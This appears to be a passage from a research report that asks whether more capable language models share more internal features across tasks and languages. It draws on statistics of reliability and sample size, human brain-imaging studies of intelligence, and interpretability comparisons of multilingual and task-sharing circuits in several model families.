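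Low reliability also shrinks the differences we measure between groups of models. Karvelis and Diaconescu wrote their paper partly to correct psychologists who thought group comparisons avoided this problem. If reasoning models truly exceeded other models in sharing by 0.8 standard deviations, a measure with a reliability of 0.4 would show a difference of about 0.5 (0.8 × √0.4). Dividing models into "more capable" and "less capable" halves is worse than using their actual scores, because it also discards the differences within each half.

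Repeating the measurement with new prompts and averaging the results can make it more reliable. In the example based on Han's overlap figures, averaging 16 independent measurements would cut the error variance from 1 to 1/16 and raise the reliability from 0.2 to 0.8. Averaging reduces only errors that differ from one measurement to the next. If a method consistently overestimates sharing in one model, perhaps because that model's sparse autoencoder is worse, repeating it with new prompts would reproduce the same wrong ranking and make the measure look reliable.

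### Too few models, and too many relatives

Interpretability studies often cover only a handful of models, because examining each one takes a lot of work. With so few cases, even a large correlation can arise by chance. A correlation r among n models is significant at the 5% level if

r × √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

exceeds a critical value, which is 2.776 for six models. This gives the following thresholds.

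| Number of models | Smallest significant correlation |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 0.28 |

Even a correlation of 0.81 among six models is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.98. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of six models would reach significance only about one time in six, so failing to find a correlation is very little evidence against the weak claim. Any study that did reach significance would overstate the correlation, because with six models a correlation below 0.81 is not significant.

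Researchers need many more models for a reasonable chance of success. By the formula Karvelis and Diaconescu give, an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 requires 29 models. If poor reliability reduces the correlation to 0.3, it requires 85. Splitting the sample at the median would raise the 29 to just over 40.

These figures assume that the models are independent cases, but models from the same family are not. A family is a set of models that one developer builds to a similar design, often from much the same training data. Six models might be a large and a small version from each of three developers. If the two models in each pair were alike in both sharing and capability, the study would have only three independent cases, and the threshold would be 0.997 instead of 0.81. Real pairs are less alike than that, so the appropriate threshold lies between the two. The near-copies on public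 leaderboards are even less independent, and each adds almost no information.

Taking all the models from one family avoids differences between developers, but then the models differ mainly in size. In such a family, both sharing and the number of layers could easily correlate above 0.9 with capability. Even if the significance test ruled out chance, size could still explain the correlation between sharing and capability.

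## Brain activity and individual differences in human ability

Neuroscientists have asked almost the same question about people. They found brain regions that many tasks activate, then tested whether activity in those regions explains why some people score higher than others on tests of ability. Research on people has some advantages over research on AI models. Healthy brains are similar in size and structure, one study can include hundreds or thousands of people, and researchers can measure both ability and the activity shared across tasks in the same people.

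### The multiple-demand network

In 2000 the neuroscientist John Duncan and colleagues scanned 13 people while they did spatial, verbal and perceptual-motor tasks. For each kind, the researchers compared a task that loads heavily on the general factor with a similar one that loads on it only lightly. The heavily loaded tasks produced extra activity mainly in the lateral frontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobes, and in much the same places for all three kinds. Under Thomson's sampling explanation, in which the general factor reflects a broad sample of mental processes, the extra activity should have been spread across many parts of the brain. Duncan's group concluded that general intelligence derives from a specific frontal system that helps control many forms of behaviour.

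The scans support a narrower conclusion because they measured *mean task-evoked activity*, the average rise in activity that a task produces across participants. That average can't explain why one of the 13 participants reasoned better than another. The tasks that load heavily on the general factor may also have been harder, so the extra activity might reflect difficulty alone.

Larger studies have since mapped the frontal and parietal regions of the multiple-demand network in more detail. *Task and stimulus coding in the multiple-demand network* describes a map based on 449 people in the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain scans and test scores. Ten core regions on each side of the brain showed the strongest shared response to three kinds of demand, and 17 other regions showed a weaker one. According to *Cognitive control networks in human and macaque*, the pattern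 of activity varies somewhat between demands but still overlaps strongly.

*Structure, function and connectivity fingerprints of the frontal eye field* describes an earlier test in which people did easy and hard versions of tasks such as arithmetic and remembering locations. The researchers analysed each brain in its own shape instead of first fitting them all to a common template. AlKhamissi's and Jamaa's groups used the same easy-versus-hard design when they gave sums to language models.

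Brain damage provides evidence similar to ablation. *Spatiotemporal characterisation of information coding in the multiple demand network* cites findings that people with more damage to the network lose more *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve new problems, while damage to nearby language regions doesn't predict the loss. *Neural Contributions to Reduced Fluid Intelligence across the Adult Lifespan* adds that evidence from temporary stimulation through the skull also supports this link. People evidently need these regions to reason well, and differences in damage can explain why one patient reasons worse than another. The network can explain differences between healthy people only if it works better in some than in others.

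### Activity that rises with difficulty

*Activity in the fronto-parietal multiple-demand network is robustly associated with individual differences* (Assem, Blank and colleagues, 2020) looked for such a difference in 216 people. The researchers used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen levels as a sign of nerve-cell activity. In the scanner, participants watched squares light up in a grid and then chose which of two grids showed the same squares. They had to remember four squares in the easy condition and eight in the hard one. People with stronger activity in the multiple-demand network were faster and more accurate. Among the 114 who took a separate test of fluid intelligence, those with stronger activity also scored higher.

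Someone who is wide awake, or whose scan has little noise, might show stronger activity throughout the brain. To check for this, Assem and colleagues also measured activity in the brain's language network while participants read. It was weakly related to performance on the memory task, but not after the researchers controlled for activity in the multiple-demand network. Activity in the multiple-demand network was still related to performance after they controlled for activity in the language network.

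An earlier analysis by the group, with 140 people, indicates the size of the effect. It measured how much more active the network was in the hard condition than in the easy one. This difference correlated 0.33 with accuracy on the memory task and, in the 63 people who took an IQ test, 0.36 with IQ, which means it accounted for about 13% of the variance in IQ. With only 63 people, the true correlation with IQ could plausibly be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.56. Activity in the hard condition compared with rest correlated only 0.17 with IQ, and activity in the easy condition only 0.01, and neither correlation was significant. IQ was therefore more closely related to how much activity rose with difficulty than to how active the network was.

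Sripada, Angstadt and colleagues (2020), in *Toward a "treadmill test" for cognition*, used a much larger sample of 967 people from the Human Connectome Project. The title refers to the way doctors learn more about a heart by making it work hard. Participants did seven tasks in the scanner, which gave 15 contrasts, each comparing two conditions or one condition with rest. The researchers estimated each person's general ability from ten other tests. For each contrast, they then did the following:

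1. They summarised each person's map of brain activity as 75 numbers, using principal component analysis.
2. They fitted a regression that predicted general ability from those numbers in nine tenths of the sample.
3. They used it to predict the ability of the remaining tenth.
4. They repeated this until they had a prediction for everyone.

They kept family members together so that no prediction used a relative's data, and adjusted for age, gender, brain size and head movement.

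The contrast that best predicted ability was the difference in brain activity between the hard and easy conditions of a working-memory task. In the hard condition, called 2-back, people say whether each picture matches the one shown two pictures earlier. In the easy condition, 0-back, they say whether it matches a single picture shown at the start. Predictions from this contrast correlated 0.50 with actual ability, compared with 0.26 for predictions from scans of people at rest, analysed in the same way. Thirteen of the 15 contrasts gave significant predictions.

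Sripada and colleagues also examined why some contrasts predicted ability better than others. They calculated each contrast's average activity in the frontoparietal network, which includes the core multiple-demand regions. Contrasts with higher averages tended to predict ability better (a correlation of 0.68 across the 15 contrasts). The researchers did the same for the default mode network, a set of regions that usually becomes less active during demanding tasks. Contrasts with a larger drop there also seemed to predict ability better, but on its own this relation was weak and not significant (−0.20). Together, the two averages correlated 0.82 with how well a contrast predicted ability.

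These last figures mean that a task which strongly activates the average person's frontoparietal network is good for detecting differences in ability, not that abler people activate the network more. The 15 contrasts came from only seven tasks done by the same people, so they are far from independent, and the evidence is weaker than the figure of 0.82 suggests.

The 0.50 figure comes from predictions that used the whole brain, so it does not measure the correlation between ability and activity in the multiple-demand network. The most useful regions also differed from task to task. In one frontal region, the pre-supplementary motor area, more activity during the 2-back condition predicted higher ability, but more activity during the 0-back condition predicted lower ability. A region can therefore be active in both conditions even though its activity relates to ability in opposite ways.

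### When abler people show less activity

Researchers have long found both positive and negative correlations between ability and brain activity. Dunst, Benedek and colleagues (2014), in *Neural efficiency as a function of task demands*, trace the dispute to a 1988 study in which people with higher intelligence scores used less energy in various parts of the brain while working on a task, with correlations from −0.48 to −0.84. This led to the *neural efficiency hypothesis*, which holds that abler people need less brain activity to do the same task. In a later review of 54 studies, 29 supported the hypothesis, nine found the opposite, and the other 16 had results that depended on factors such as task difficulty or brain area.

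But the same task isn't equally hard for everyone. Dunst and colleagues tested whether this explains the lower activity by giving number series to 28 people with an average IQ of 93 and 30 people with an average IQ of 123. The lower group worked on easy and medium series, and the higher group on medium and hard ones. The researchers chose the series so that they could expect each group to solve about 80% of its easier set and 50% of its harder set. The lower group actually solved 62% and 48%, and the higher group 68% and 45%, so the tasks were about equally hard for the two groups.

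Dunst and colleagues found no significant difference in brain activity between the groups on sets of matched difficulty. On the medium series, which everyone had worked on, the lower group showed more activity in one region, the right insula. They concluded that more able people show less activity because the task is easier for them.

The explanation is plausible, but this experiment gives it only modest support. The difference in the insula was significant only by a lenient standard, as Dunst and colleagues acknowledge, and with 58 people they could easily have missed a real difference on the matched tasks. They also cite a 1995 study that matched difficulty in a similar way but found that, on the harder tasks, brain activity increased in the abler group and decreased in the other.

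Assem and colleagues propose that chance produced some of the negative correlations. Several of the conflicting studies had 6 to 16 participants. From their own data on 140 people, they drew 1,000 random samples of 20 and correlated network activity with accuracy in each. When they measured activity as the difference between the hard and easy conditions, 368 samples gave a significant correlation, and five of those (1.4%) had the opposite sign to the correlation across all 140 people. When they instead compared the easy condition with rest, a measure that is much less stable from one run to the next, 15.6% of the significant correlations had the opposite sign.

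Small samples and unreliable measures can therefore reverse a result, but they probably didn't produce most of the negative ones. Even a reversal rate of 15.6% would affect only a small minority of studies, and more than half of the 54 studies found less activity in more able people.

A much larger study suggests that both signs are real. In *Flexible adaptation of task-positive brain networks predicts efficiency of evidence accumulation*, Weigard, Angstadt and colleagues (2024) analysed the same 2-back and 0-back conditions in 5,198 people, some of them children aged 9 and 10 and the rest adults from the Human Connectome Project. From the speed and accuracy of each person's answers, they estimated how efficiently the person gathers relevant information before making a choice. Earlier research links this efficiency to general intelligence. The table shows how this efficiency correlated with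 average activity in three large networks, including the dorsal attention network, which helps direct attention, and the somatomotor network, which handles movement and touch.

| Network | Group | Easy condition | Hard condition | Hard minus easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontoparietal | Children | −0.27 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Frontoparietal | Adults | −0.31 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| Dorsal attention | Children | −0.07 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
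| Dorsal attention | Adults | −0.14 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Somatomotor | Children | 0.02 | −0.29 | −0.30 |
| Somatomotor | Adults | 0.12 | −0.06 | −0.27 |

More efficient people had less frontoparietal activity in the easy condition and slightly more in the hard one. A study would therefore tend to support the neural efficiency hypothesis if it used only an easy task and contradict it if it used only a hard one.

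In the frontoparietal network, the difference between the conditions predicts efficiency clearly better than activity in either one. If activity varies equally between people in both conditions, then

correlation with the difference = (r₂ − r₀) / √(2(1 − r₂₀))

where r₂ and r₀ are the correlations of efficiency with activity in the 2-back and 0-back conditions, and r₂₀ is the correlation between the two activities. For frontoparietal activity in adults, r₂₀ was 0.64, so the formula gives (0.08 + 0.31)/√(2 × 0.36), or 0.46, which is what Weigard and colleagues measured. People whose network is very active in one condition tend to have a very active network in the other too. Much of that general level has little to do with efficiency, and subtracting one condition from the other removes it.

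The remaining correlation could arise because ability affects brain activity, rather than the reverse. People who find the 0-back condition trivial have little reason to exert effort on it, and people who struggle with the 2-back condition may give up. Dunst and colleagues mention giving up as a common explanation for lower activity in less able people. The rise in activity would then show how people respond to difficulty without explaining why some people find the task harder. Weigard and colleagues also measured efficiency on the same task that people did in the scanner, so part of the correlation may be specific to that task.

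### Regions that are active on every task

Most of these studies measured each person's brain activity on one task at a time. To study what tasks share, researchers need to measure each person on several of them. In *Neuroimaging evidence for a network sampling theory of individual differences*, Soreq, Violante and colleagues (2021) scanned 60 young adults as they did 12 tasks from an established intelligence test. Their theory, a modern version of Thomson's, holds that each task draws on its own combination of brain regions and connections, that these combinations overlap heavily, and that ability depends on how well the brain forms the right combination for each task.

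For two average tasks, about two thirds of the brain locations active on either were active on both. This figure isn't comparable with the 3.0% overlap Han's group found in important neurons when two tasks came from different domains. Each location in a brain scan contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, so two tasks could activate the same location while using different neurons in it. The studies also measured different things. Soreq and colleagues recorded which locations were active, whereas Han's group estimated which neurons mattered to the answer.

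If Thomson was right, tasks that activate similar brain regions should also draw on similar abilities. Soreq and colleagues measured similarity in ability with data from two online studies of more than 60,000 people, including 44,780 in the first study, which Adam Hampshire and colleagues published in 2012. Scores on the 12 tasks fell into visuospatial, reasoning and verbal groups. Across the 66 pairs of tasks, similarity in ability correlated 0.63 with overlap in brain activity. The sampling explanation predicts this kind of relation for components in language models.

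The three groups don't count against a general factor, although Hampshire's team presented them as evidence that intelligence has several separate parts. The team's analysis, unlike Burnell's analysis of language models, required the three factors to be uncorrelated, so it could not have found a general factor above them.

Soreq and colleagues next trained a program to identify which of the 12 tasks a person was doing from one minute of scan data, and tested it on people who were not in the training data. The program scored 74% using activity and connectivity (how closely the activity of two regions rises and falls together) from the whole cortex. Guessing would score about 8%. The program still scored 52% using only data from regions active on all 12 tasks, so those regions behave differently from task to task.

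*Integrated intelligence from distributed brain activity* (Duncan, Assem and Shashidhara, 2020) proposes a function for the multiple-demand network that fits this finding. It suggests that fluid intelligence depends on focusing on the parts of a problem and organising them into the structure the problem requires. A network that did this would be active on every demanding task, but its detailed activity would depend on the problem.

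Soreq and colleagues counted how many of each person's 36 one-minute recordings the program identified correctly. People whose recordings were easier to identify did better on the tasks overall. The correlation was 0.39 when the program used connectivity across the whole cortex. Activity and connectivity within the regions active on all 12 tasks did not strongly predict performance.

Assem's group and Soreq's measured different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Assem's group measured how strongly the shared regions respond, while Soreq's measured how distinctive the activity patterns in those regions are for each task. A person's network could respond strongly to difficulty and still have patterns that are hard to tell apart. Soreq's sample was also small for this purpose, with 58 people after the researchers excluded two outliers. A study of that size would miss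 a true correlation of 0.3 at least a quarter of the time, and the observed correlation of 0.39 is compatible with a true value from about 0.15 to 0.59.

Soreq and colleagues interpret their result to mean that more able people use brain states that are more specific to each task and overlap less between tasks. They use this to explain Spearman's observation that the general factor accounts for less of the variance among people who score highly. If they are right, sharing decreases with ability in people, whereas Anthropic's comparison of Claude models suggests that it increases with ability in AI models.

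The program's success doesn't measure overlap directly, though. If two people's brain states for arithmetic and spelling overlapped equally, but one of them fidgeted in the scanner or kept changing strategy, that person's recordings would be harder to identify. The program learned from other people's scans, so it would also do worse with anyone who approached the tasks in an unusual way. Weaker performers might well be less consistent or less typical, and either difference would produce the correlation.

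### Averages hide detail

Averaging activity or connectivity over a whole brain region may discard much of what distinguishes more able people. In *The neural basis of intelligence in fine-grained cortical topographies*, Feilong, Guntupalli and Haxby (2021) tested this with data from 876 people in the Human Connectome Project. They divided the cortex into 360 regions, each containing about 165 measuring points. Their coarse measure was the average connectivity between one region and each of the others. Their fine measure was the connectivity of each point after subtracting the regional averages.

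Suppose two points in one region have connection strengths of 0.6 and 0.2 with another region in one person, and 0.3 and 0.5 in a second person. Each person's average is 0.4, so the coarse measure would show no difference between them, but the fine measure would show one.

Fine detail is hard to compare because it is arranged differently in each brain. Feilong and colleagues used hyperalignment, which matches points in different brains by their patterns of connections rather than by their positions. They then predicted general intelligence from one region at a time, in people whose data they had not used to fit the prediction. In data recorded during tasks, a region's fine measure explained 27.3% of the variance on average, compared with 14.9% for its coarse measure. The fine measure did better in all 360 regions. When the researchers matched brains with a standard method instead, the fine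 measure explained only 17.6%.

The regions that best predicted intelligence were mostly in the default mode and frontoparietal networks. The default mode network usually becomes less active on demanding tasks, so a search for regions with a strong average response would tend to miss it. Even the least predictive region explained 11.2% of the variance, a correlation of about 0.34 between predicted and measured intelligence. If every part of the cortex contains some information about ability, predicting ability from a shared region doesn't show that the region is especially important.

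### How consistently scans rank people

Weak correlations with mean activity could also reflect poor measurement, since a task can activate a region in almost everyone without giving a stable ranking of individuals. *Impact of analytic decisions on test–retest reliability of individual and group estimates* (Demidenko, Mumford and Poldrack, 2024) examined this in three samples of 60, 81 and 119 people, who repeatedly did a task in which they expected to win or lose money. The study analysed the scans in 240 ways, varying the amount of image blurring, the correction for head movement and the conditions compared. Even the best analysis gave a median reliability of only 0.43 to 0.55, depending on the sample.

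Sripada and colleagues used existing repeat tests of 46 people to estimate that their measure of general ability had a reliability of 0.78. Combined with a reliability of 0.5 for the scan, this would reduce a true correlation of 0.5 to a measured correlation of about 0.31.

The reliability of scans during a reward task is only a rough guide to that of scans during reasoning, which can be more reliable. Assem's group analyzed 140 people and found that the difference in network activity between hard and easy conditions correlated 0.73 between two runs in the same session. They averaged activity across 18 regions, which reduces noise, and located the most responsive parts of each region separately in every person.

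The two groups disagree about which comparison is more reliable. Assem's group found that comparing hard with easy conditions gave more stable results than comparing either with rest. Demidenko and colleagues got higher reliability by comparing a condition with the unmodelled parts of the scan, which serve as a baseline, than by comparing it with a neutral condition, but they add that this gain made the results harder to interpret. For example, people differ in the blood vessels of their brains, which could affect comparisons with rest in the same way each time. The measure would then rank people consistently by something other than how their brains respond to the task.

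### Mean activity and methods for models

Mean activity can predict ability fairly well when researchers measure how it changes with difficulty and combine several networks. Among the adults in Weigard's study, these changes in seven large networks, taken together, predicted efficiency with a correlation of 0.55. A detailed map of changes across the whole cortex explained 36% of the variance, equivalent to a correlation of 0.60, so averaging within networks lost little predictive power. Regions other than those that respond to many demands also contributed to the prediction. In both age groups, the somatomotor network contributed about as much as the dorsal attention network, but in the opposite direction.

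The result resembles the weak claim about models, except that a strong response in the multiple-demand network on one task doesn't show that a person uses the network on more tasks than other people do. Soreq and colleagues came closest to measuring that, and they interpreted their results as less sharing in more able people. None of these imaging studies changed activity in the network to see whether ability changed, so they can't support the equivalent of the strong claim for people. The studies also aren't fully independent, because Sripada's and Feilong's groups and part of Weigard's study used the same collection of scans.

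Researchers could apply several of these methods to language models. Assem's group used one run to choose the most responsive locations in each brain and another to measure their response, so that chance variation in the first run could not inflate the result. Researchers could similarly choose units using one set of prompts and measure them on another. They could also check whether a second set of units, such as those that respond to language, predicts capability just as well.

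Dunst's way of matching difficulty would be even easier to use, because she and her colleagues chose their number series with the simplest form of item response theory, which researchers already apply to AI models. By its formula, a model should solve 80% of problems 1.39 units below its capability. Researchers could choose an easy and a hard set for each model this way and compare the activity the two sets produce. If strong models differed from weak ones only when all of them worked on the same problems, the difference would probably reflect how hard the problems were for each model.

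The idea of neural efficiency is harder to apply to AI models. A standard transformer performs about the same amount of computation for each token whether the problem is easy or hard, and smaller activations don't reduce that amount. The number of tokens a reasoning model writes before answering is a closer counterpart to human effort.

Neurons in different models don't correspond by position, so it could help to match components by what they do, as Feilong's group matched points in different brains. Sripada's precaution of keeping relatives on the same side of the split is just as relevant. If a large and a small version of the same model were separated, predictions could succeed by relying only on features that identify the family.

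The number of models limits how far researchers can copy the rest of Sripada's method. Sripada and colleagues fitted 75 weights to data from hundreds of people. With 30 models, a regression on 75 measures could fit every score perfectly even if none of the measures was related to capability. Studies of models therefore need either far more models or a few measures chosen in advance.

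## Whether more capable models share more

Two studies of about 20 language models each found that the better models shared more between languages. Sharing between tasks has more to do with general capability, but no study appears to have measured it in many models and compared it with their benchmark scores. The evidence on tasks is mixed and comes from small groups of models.

A model could use the same features for a question in every language and still use separate features for each kind of question. Finding the opposite of "small" is the same problem in French and in Chinese, so a model can reuse almost everything except the words. Arithmetic and social reasoning are different problems, so a model may have less to reuse between them.

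### Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model

When Anthropic compared Claude 3.5 Haiku with a smaller model, it counted all active features, whether or not the models needed them. The researchers had Claude translate paragraphs on a wide range of topics into French and Chinese. They found features with a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and learns to reproduce the outputs of a model's blocks of neurons from a few active features. For each paragraph, pair of languages and layer, they calculated overlap in the same way as for two lists of neurons, dividing the number of features active in both versions by the number active in at least one.

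Some features are active on almost any text, so even unrelated paragraphs have some active features in common. The researchers measured this baseline overlap using unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Overlap between translations beyond the baseline probably comes from features that respond to the paragraph's meaning.

Sharing was highest in the middle layers, while features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language. Sharing was higher in Haiku than in the smaller model, and the difference was especially large between Chinese and either English or French. English and French use the same alphabet and have many similar words, which may help a small model use the same features for both, but Chinese doesn't have these similarities to either language.

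The comparison between models counted active features whether or not they were influential, so it doesn't establish that the larger model depends on more shared ones. When Haiku named the opposite of "small" in three languages, 20 of the 27 features in the groups that the researchers labelled multilingual were active in all three, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in the simplified circuits for all three. Haiku does rely on some shared features. When the researchers replaced its features for smallness with features for heat taken from an English prompt, it gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.

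A comparison of only two models also cannot show which of their differences matters. Haiku is larger, but it may also have learned from more text, or from more Chinese text. The dictionaries of features may have differed too. In related work, the company trained dictionaries of up to 30 million features for Haiku and up to 10 million for a small 18-layer model. A larger dictionary can split one broad feature into several narrow ones, which changes the measured overlap even if the model works the same way. The result therefore fits the rival explanation and the weak claim equally well.

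### Sharing between languages in 21 models

Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) made a much larger comparison in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*. They tested 21 models from five families, with 125 million to 14 billion parameters, and measured sharing with 1,012 sentences translated into ten languages. They then trained each model further on English examples of five tasks, including reading comprehension and topic classification, and tested it on the same tasks in up to nine other languages. A model's transfer score is its average accuracy in those other languages.

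The most successful of their four measures of sharing was Interlingual Local Overlap (ILO). For each token, it finds the five tokens with the most similar activations across all ten languages. ILO is high when these five tokens often come from other languages and cover many languages. It is 0 if the languages are completely separate and 1 if they are completely mixed. Its rank correlation with the transfer score was 0.90.

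The table gives results for six of the models on three of the measures. Neuron correlation is how closely a neuron's activity on sentences in one language tracks its activity on their translations, averaged over all neurons. Token mixing is the share of tokens for which the model's activity looks more typical of another language than of the token's own.

| Model | ILO | Neuron correlation | Token mixing | Transfer score |
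|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.65 |

Size alone can't explain the relation between ILO and transfer. SmolLM3-3B has fewer than half as many parameters as OPT-6.7B or BLOOM-7.1B, yet it has a higher ILO and transfer score than either. Holmström and colleagues found that ILO still predicted transfer after they controlled for parameter count, and that it also predicted transfer within model families. They tested the within-family result by shuffling transfer scores among models of the same family 10,000 times and checking how often the shuffled scores produced as strong a correlation.

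Controlling for size doesn't remove the effect of training data, which differed greatly between families. The Qwen3 models were trained on about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages, the BLOOM models on 350 billion tokens in 46 languages, and the OPT models on 180 billion tokens that were mostly English. Comparing models within a family removes much of that difference, but in most families the larger models both share more and transfer better. Size and data together could therefore still account for the correlation.

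The transfer score measures accuracy in languages other than English, which sharing between languages should improve, rather than general capability. A model that reads better in every language will also get a higher score, so the score partly reflects general ability, but the average alone isn't enough to tell how much. A harder test of the weak claim would be whether ILO also predicts how well models of equal size do in English.

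ILO doesn't count shared components either, because it compares whole patterns of activity. Neuron correlation is closer to sharing as defined in this report. It was also higher in models with better transfer, but that relation depended on differences between model families.

Token mixing ranked some models misleadingly, which is a reason for caution in any comparison of sharing between models. It scored XGLM-4.5B as mixing its 30 languages no more than the mostly English OPT-6.7B does, although XGLM-4.5B transfers much better. The measure keeps only the directions that account for 98% of the variance in a model's activity. In Qwen3-8B, two directions are enough, and most of the information about a token's language lies in the discarded directions, so the languages look alike. In XGLM-4.5B, the measure keeps 1,702 directions, and the differences between languages remain visible. Two models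 can therefore get very different scores because the variance in their activity is spread differently across directions.

The fourth measure, CKA, compares the overall arrangement of activity in two languages. It had no relation to transfer in these 21 models, but *From Neurons to Semantics* (2025) had reported that CKA correlated 0.76 with multilingual performance and 0.68 with transfer.

### Newer models of the same size

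Comparing successive generations of similarly sized models is another way to reduce the influence of size. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this with 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*. They counted a neuron as important to a language if removing it consistently changed the model's output by more than a set amount, so their measure concerns which neurons a model needs. They tested English, Chinese, French, German, Thai and Swahili and calculated

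ratio = neurons important to all six languages / average number of other neurons important to each language

Within groups of similarly sized models from the same series, this ratio had an average correlation of 0.92 with scores on translated tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. The relation was also generally positive across families, and the Gemma models had the highest ratios and scores. Because these tests resemble the benchmarks used to derive the general factor, these results are the closest thing to a direct test of the weak claim, at least for sharing between languages.

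The groups are tiny, however. One contains only Qwen1.5-7B, Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and with three models even a correlation of 0.99 is not statistically significant. Chance is a less likely explanation when several groups show the same pattern, but better training data could also explain it, since developers usually improve their data with each generation.

The ratio is also very sensitive to a model's weakest language, because a neuron that matters to only five of the six languages doesn't count as shared. Suppose that 100 neurons matter to all six languages and another 100 matter to every language except Swahili. The average number of other neurons per language is then 500/6, or 83, and the ratio is 1.2. If the model learns more Swahili and starts to use 50 of the second group for it, the ratio triples to 150/42, or 3.6, though the other five languages share the same neurons as before.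 More Swahili text in the training data would raise both the ratio and the Swahili test scores, as the rival explanation predicts.

### Small models trained for comparison

Researchers can control the training data by training their own models. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on five languages and scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over them:

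H = −Σ pₗ log pₗ

Here pₗ is the share of the feature's active passages in language l. After rescaling, a feature active in only one language scores 0, and one equally active in all five scores 1.

In 12-layer models, scores rose in the middle layers and fell again towards the output. The pattern was the same whether English made up 20% or 90% of the training data, and it also appeared in Llama-3.2-1B. In four-layer models, all layers had similar scores. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that the pattern requires a minimum model size. But they trained the four-layer models on translated children's stories and the 12-layer models on web text, so the difference could also come from the data.

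Their models still did worse in some languages than in others, despite the shared features. They trace this partly to weak features in the late layers, which turn a shared meaning into words of a particular language. Sharing features in the middle layers is therefore not enough for good performance.

Sharing can also vary when size and the amount of data stay the same. For *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) trained models of the same design, each on English and one of 15 other languages, with 64 million sentences per language. The overlap between the two languages in the neurons for English grammar depended on how similar their syntax was. The other language's influence helped with English grammar when the two languages were similar and interfered when they were very different. A measure of sharing can therefore rise without any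 gain in capability, simply because the languages a model learned are more closely related.

### Sharing between tasks in larger models

In *Interpretability of Language Models via Task Spaces*, an early study of sharing between tasks, Weber, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) trained models with about 27, 70 and 203 million parameters on the same Wikipedia text, changing only the model size. These models are very small by current standards, and the tasks covered only English grammar.

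Weber and colleagues treated 67 grammatical contrasts as separate tasks and grouped them into broader phenomena, such as subject–verb agreement. They briefly trained a copy of the model on one task and measured how its accuracy on the others changed. If training on "this hat" and "these hats" also helps a model choose between "this man" and "these men", the model probably treats both as cases of one rule. To compare tasks of different difficulty, they divided each gain or loss by the largest one possible, so a rise from 60% to 80% counts as 20/40, or 0.5.

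The table gives the average transfer between tasks within the same phenomenon, for six of the 12 phenomena in their results.

| Phenomenon | 27 million | 70 million | 203 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner–noun agreement | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Quantifiers | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Ellipsis | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Binding (what words like "himself" refer to) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
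| Irregular forms | −0.42 | −0.62 | −0.97 |

Average transfer across all 12 phenomena rose from 0.07 in the smallest model to 0.14 in the largest. The larger models also predicted Wikipedia text better, so transfer rose with ability as well as size. The models were trained on the same text, so differences in data can't explain this. But scale might have improved the models by increasing sharing, or increased sharing and ability separately.

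Larger models didn't transfer better across all kinds of training, since the tasks on irregular forms interfered with one another more in them. Two tasks can interfere when training on them pushes the same parameters in opposite directions, so counting shared parameters is a poor guide to whether the tasks help each other. In the largest model, transfer between two tasks had a correlation of only 0.39 with the overlap in the parameters they used, compared with 0.69 for the agreement between the directions in which they pushed those parameters.

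*Weight Patching* (2026) studied larger models and more varied tasks, and its results show no clear rise in sharing. It identified the most important attention heads and neurons for six instruction-following tasks in Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters. In all three models, only a negligible fraction of these components served most or all of the tasks. This is weak evidence that sharing doesn't rise with capability, because the 13-billion-parameter model is from an older generation than the other two and may not be the most capable.

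Differences between families can also hide an effect of size. Li and Subramani studied only fairly small models, yet in the Gemma-2 models, the circuits of heads and blocks for any two tasks overlapped by at least 62% under one attribution method. Two of the tasks, Boolean logic and working out who received an object, had identical circuits. Neuron circuits barely overlapped in any of the models, so ranking models by their shared heads and blocks might be a poor guide to their shared neurons.

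### Six strong models

Han and colleagues report neuron overlap and ablation results for each of their six models, so readers can look for a trend. The ablation losses are in percentage points of accuracy.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Loss within domains | Loss across domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small | 24 | 11.1% | 3.2% | 23.5 | 3.8 |
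| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 | 12.4% | 2.6% | 24.0 | 2.1 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 32 | 13.9% | 2.3% | 26.4 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 11.7% | 3.3% | 18.2 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 | 14.2% | 3.5% | 25.8 | 2.3 |
| Mistral-Large | 123 | 12.5% | 2.9% | 23.1 | 2.7 |

Sharing shows no clear trend with model size. The correlation between overlap and the logarithm of parameter count is 0.21 within domains and 0.37 across domains, far below the 0.81 needed for significance with six models. The ranking of models also depends on the measure. Qwen2.5-72B has the highest overlap across domains, but ablation does the most damage across domains in Mistral-Small, the smallest model.

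The relation between overlap and ability is harder to judge because all six models did well. They differ most clearly in how many of the 46 tasks they passed, from 35 for OLMo-2-32B to all 46 for Qwen2.5-72B. These two models also have the lowest and highest overlap across domains, respectively, as the weak claim predicts.

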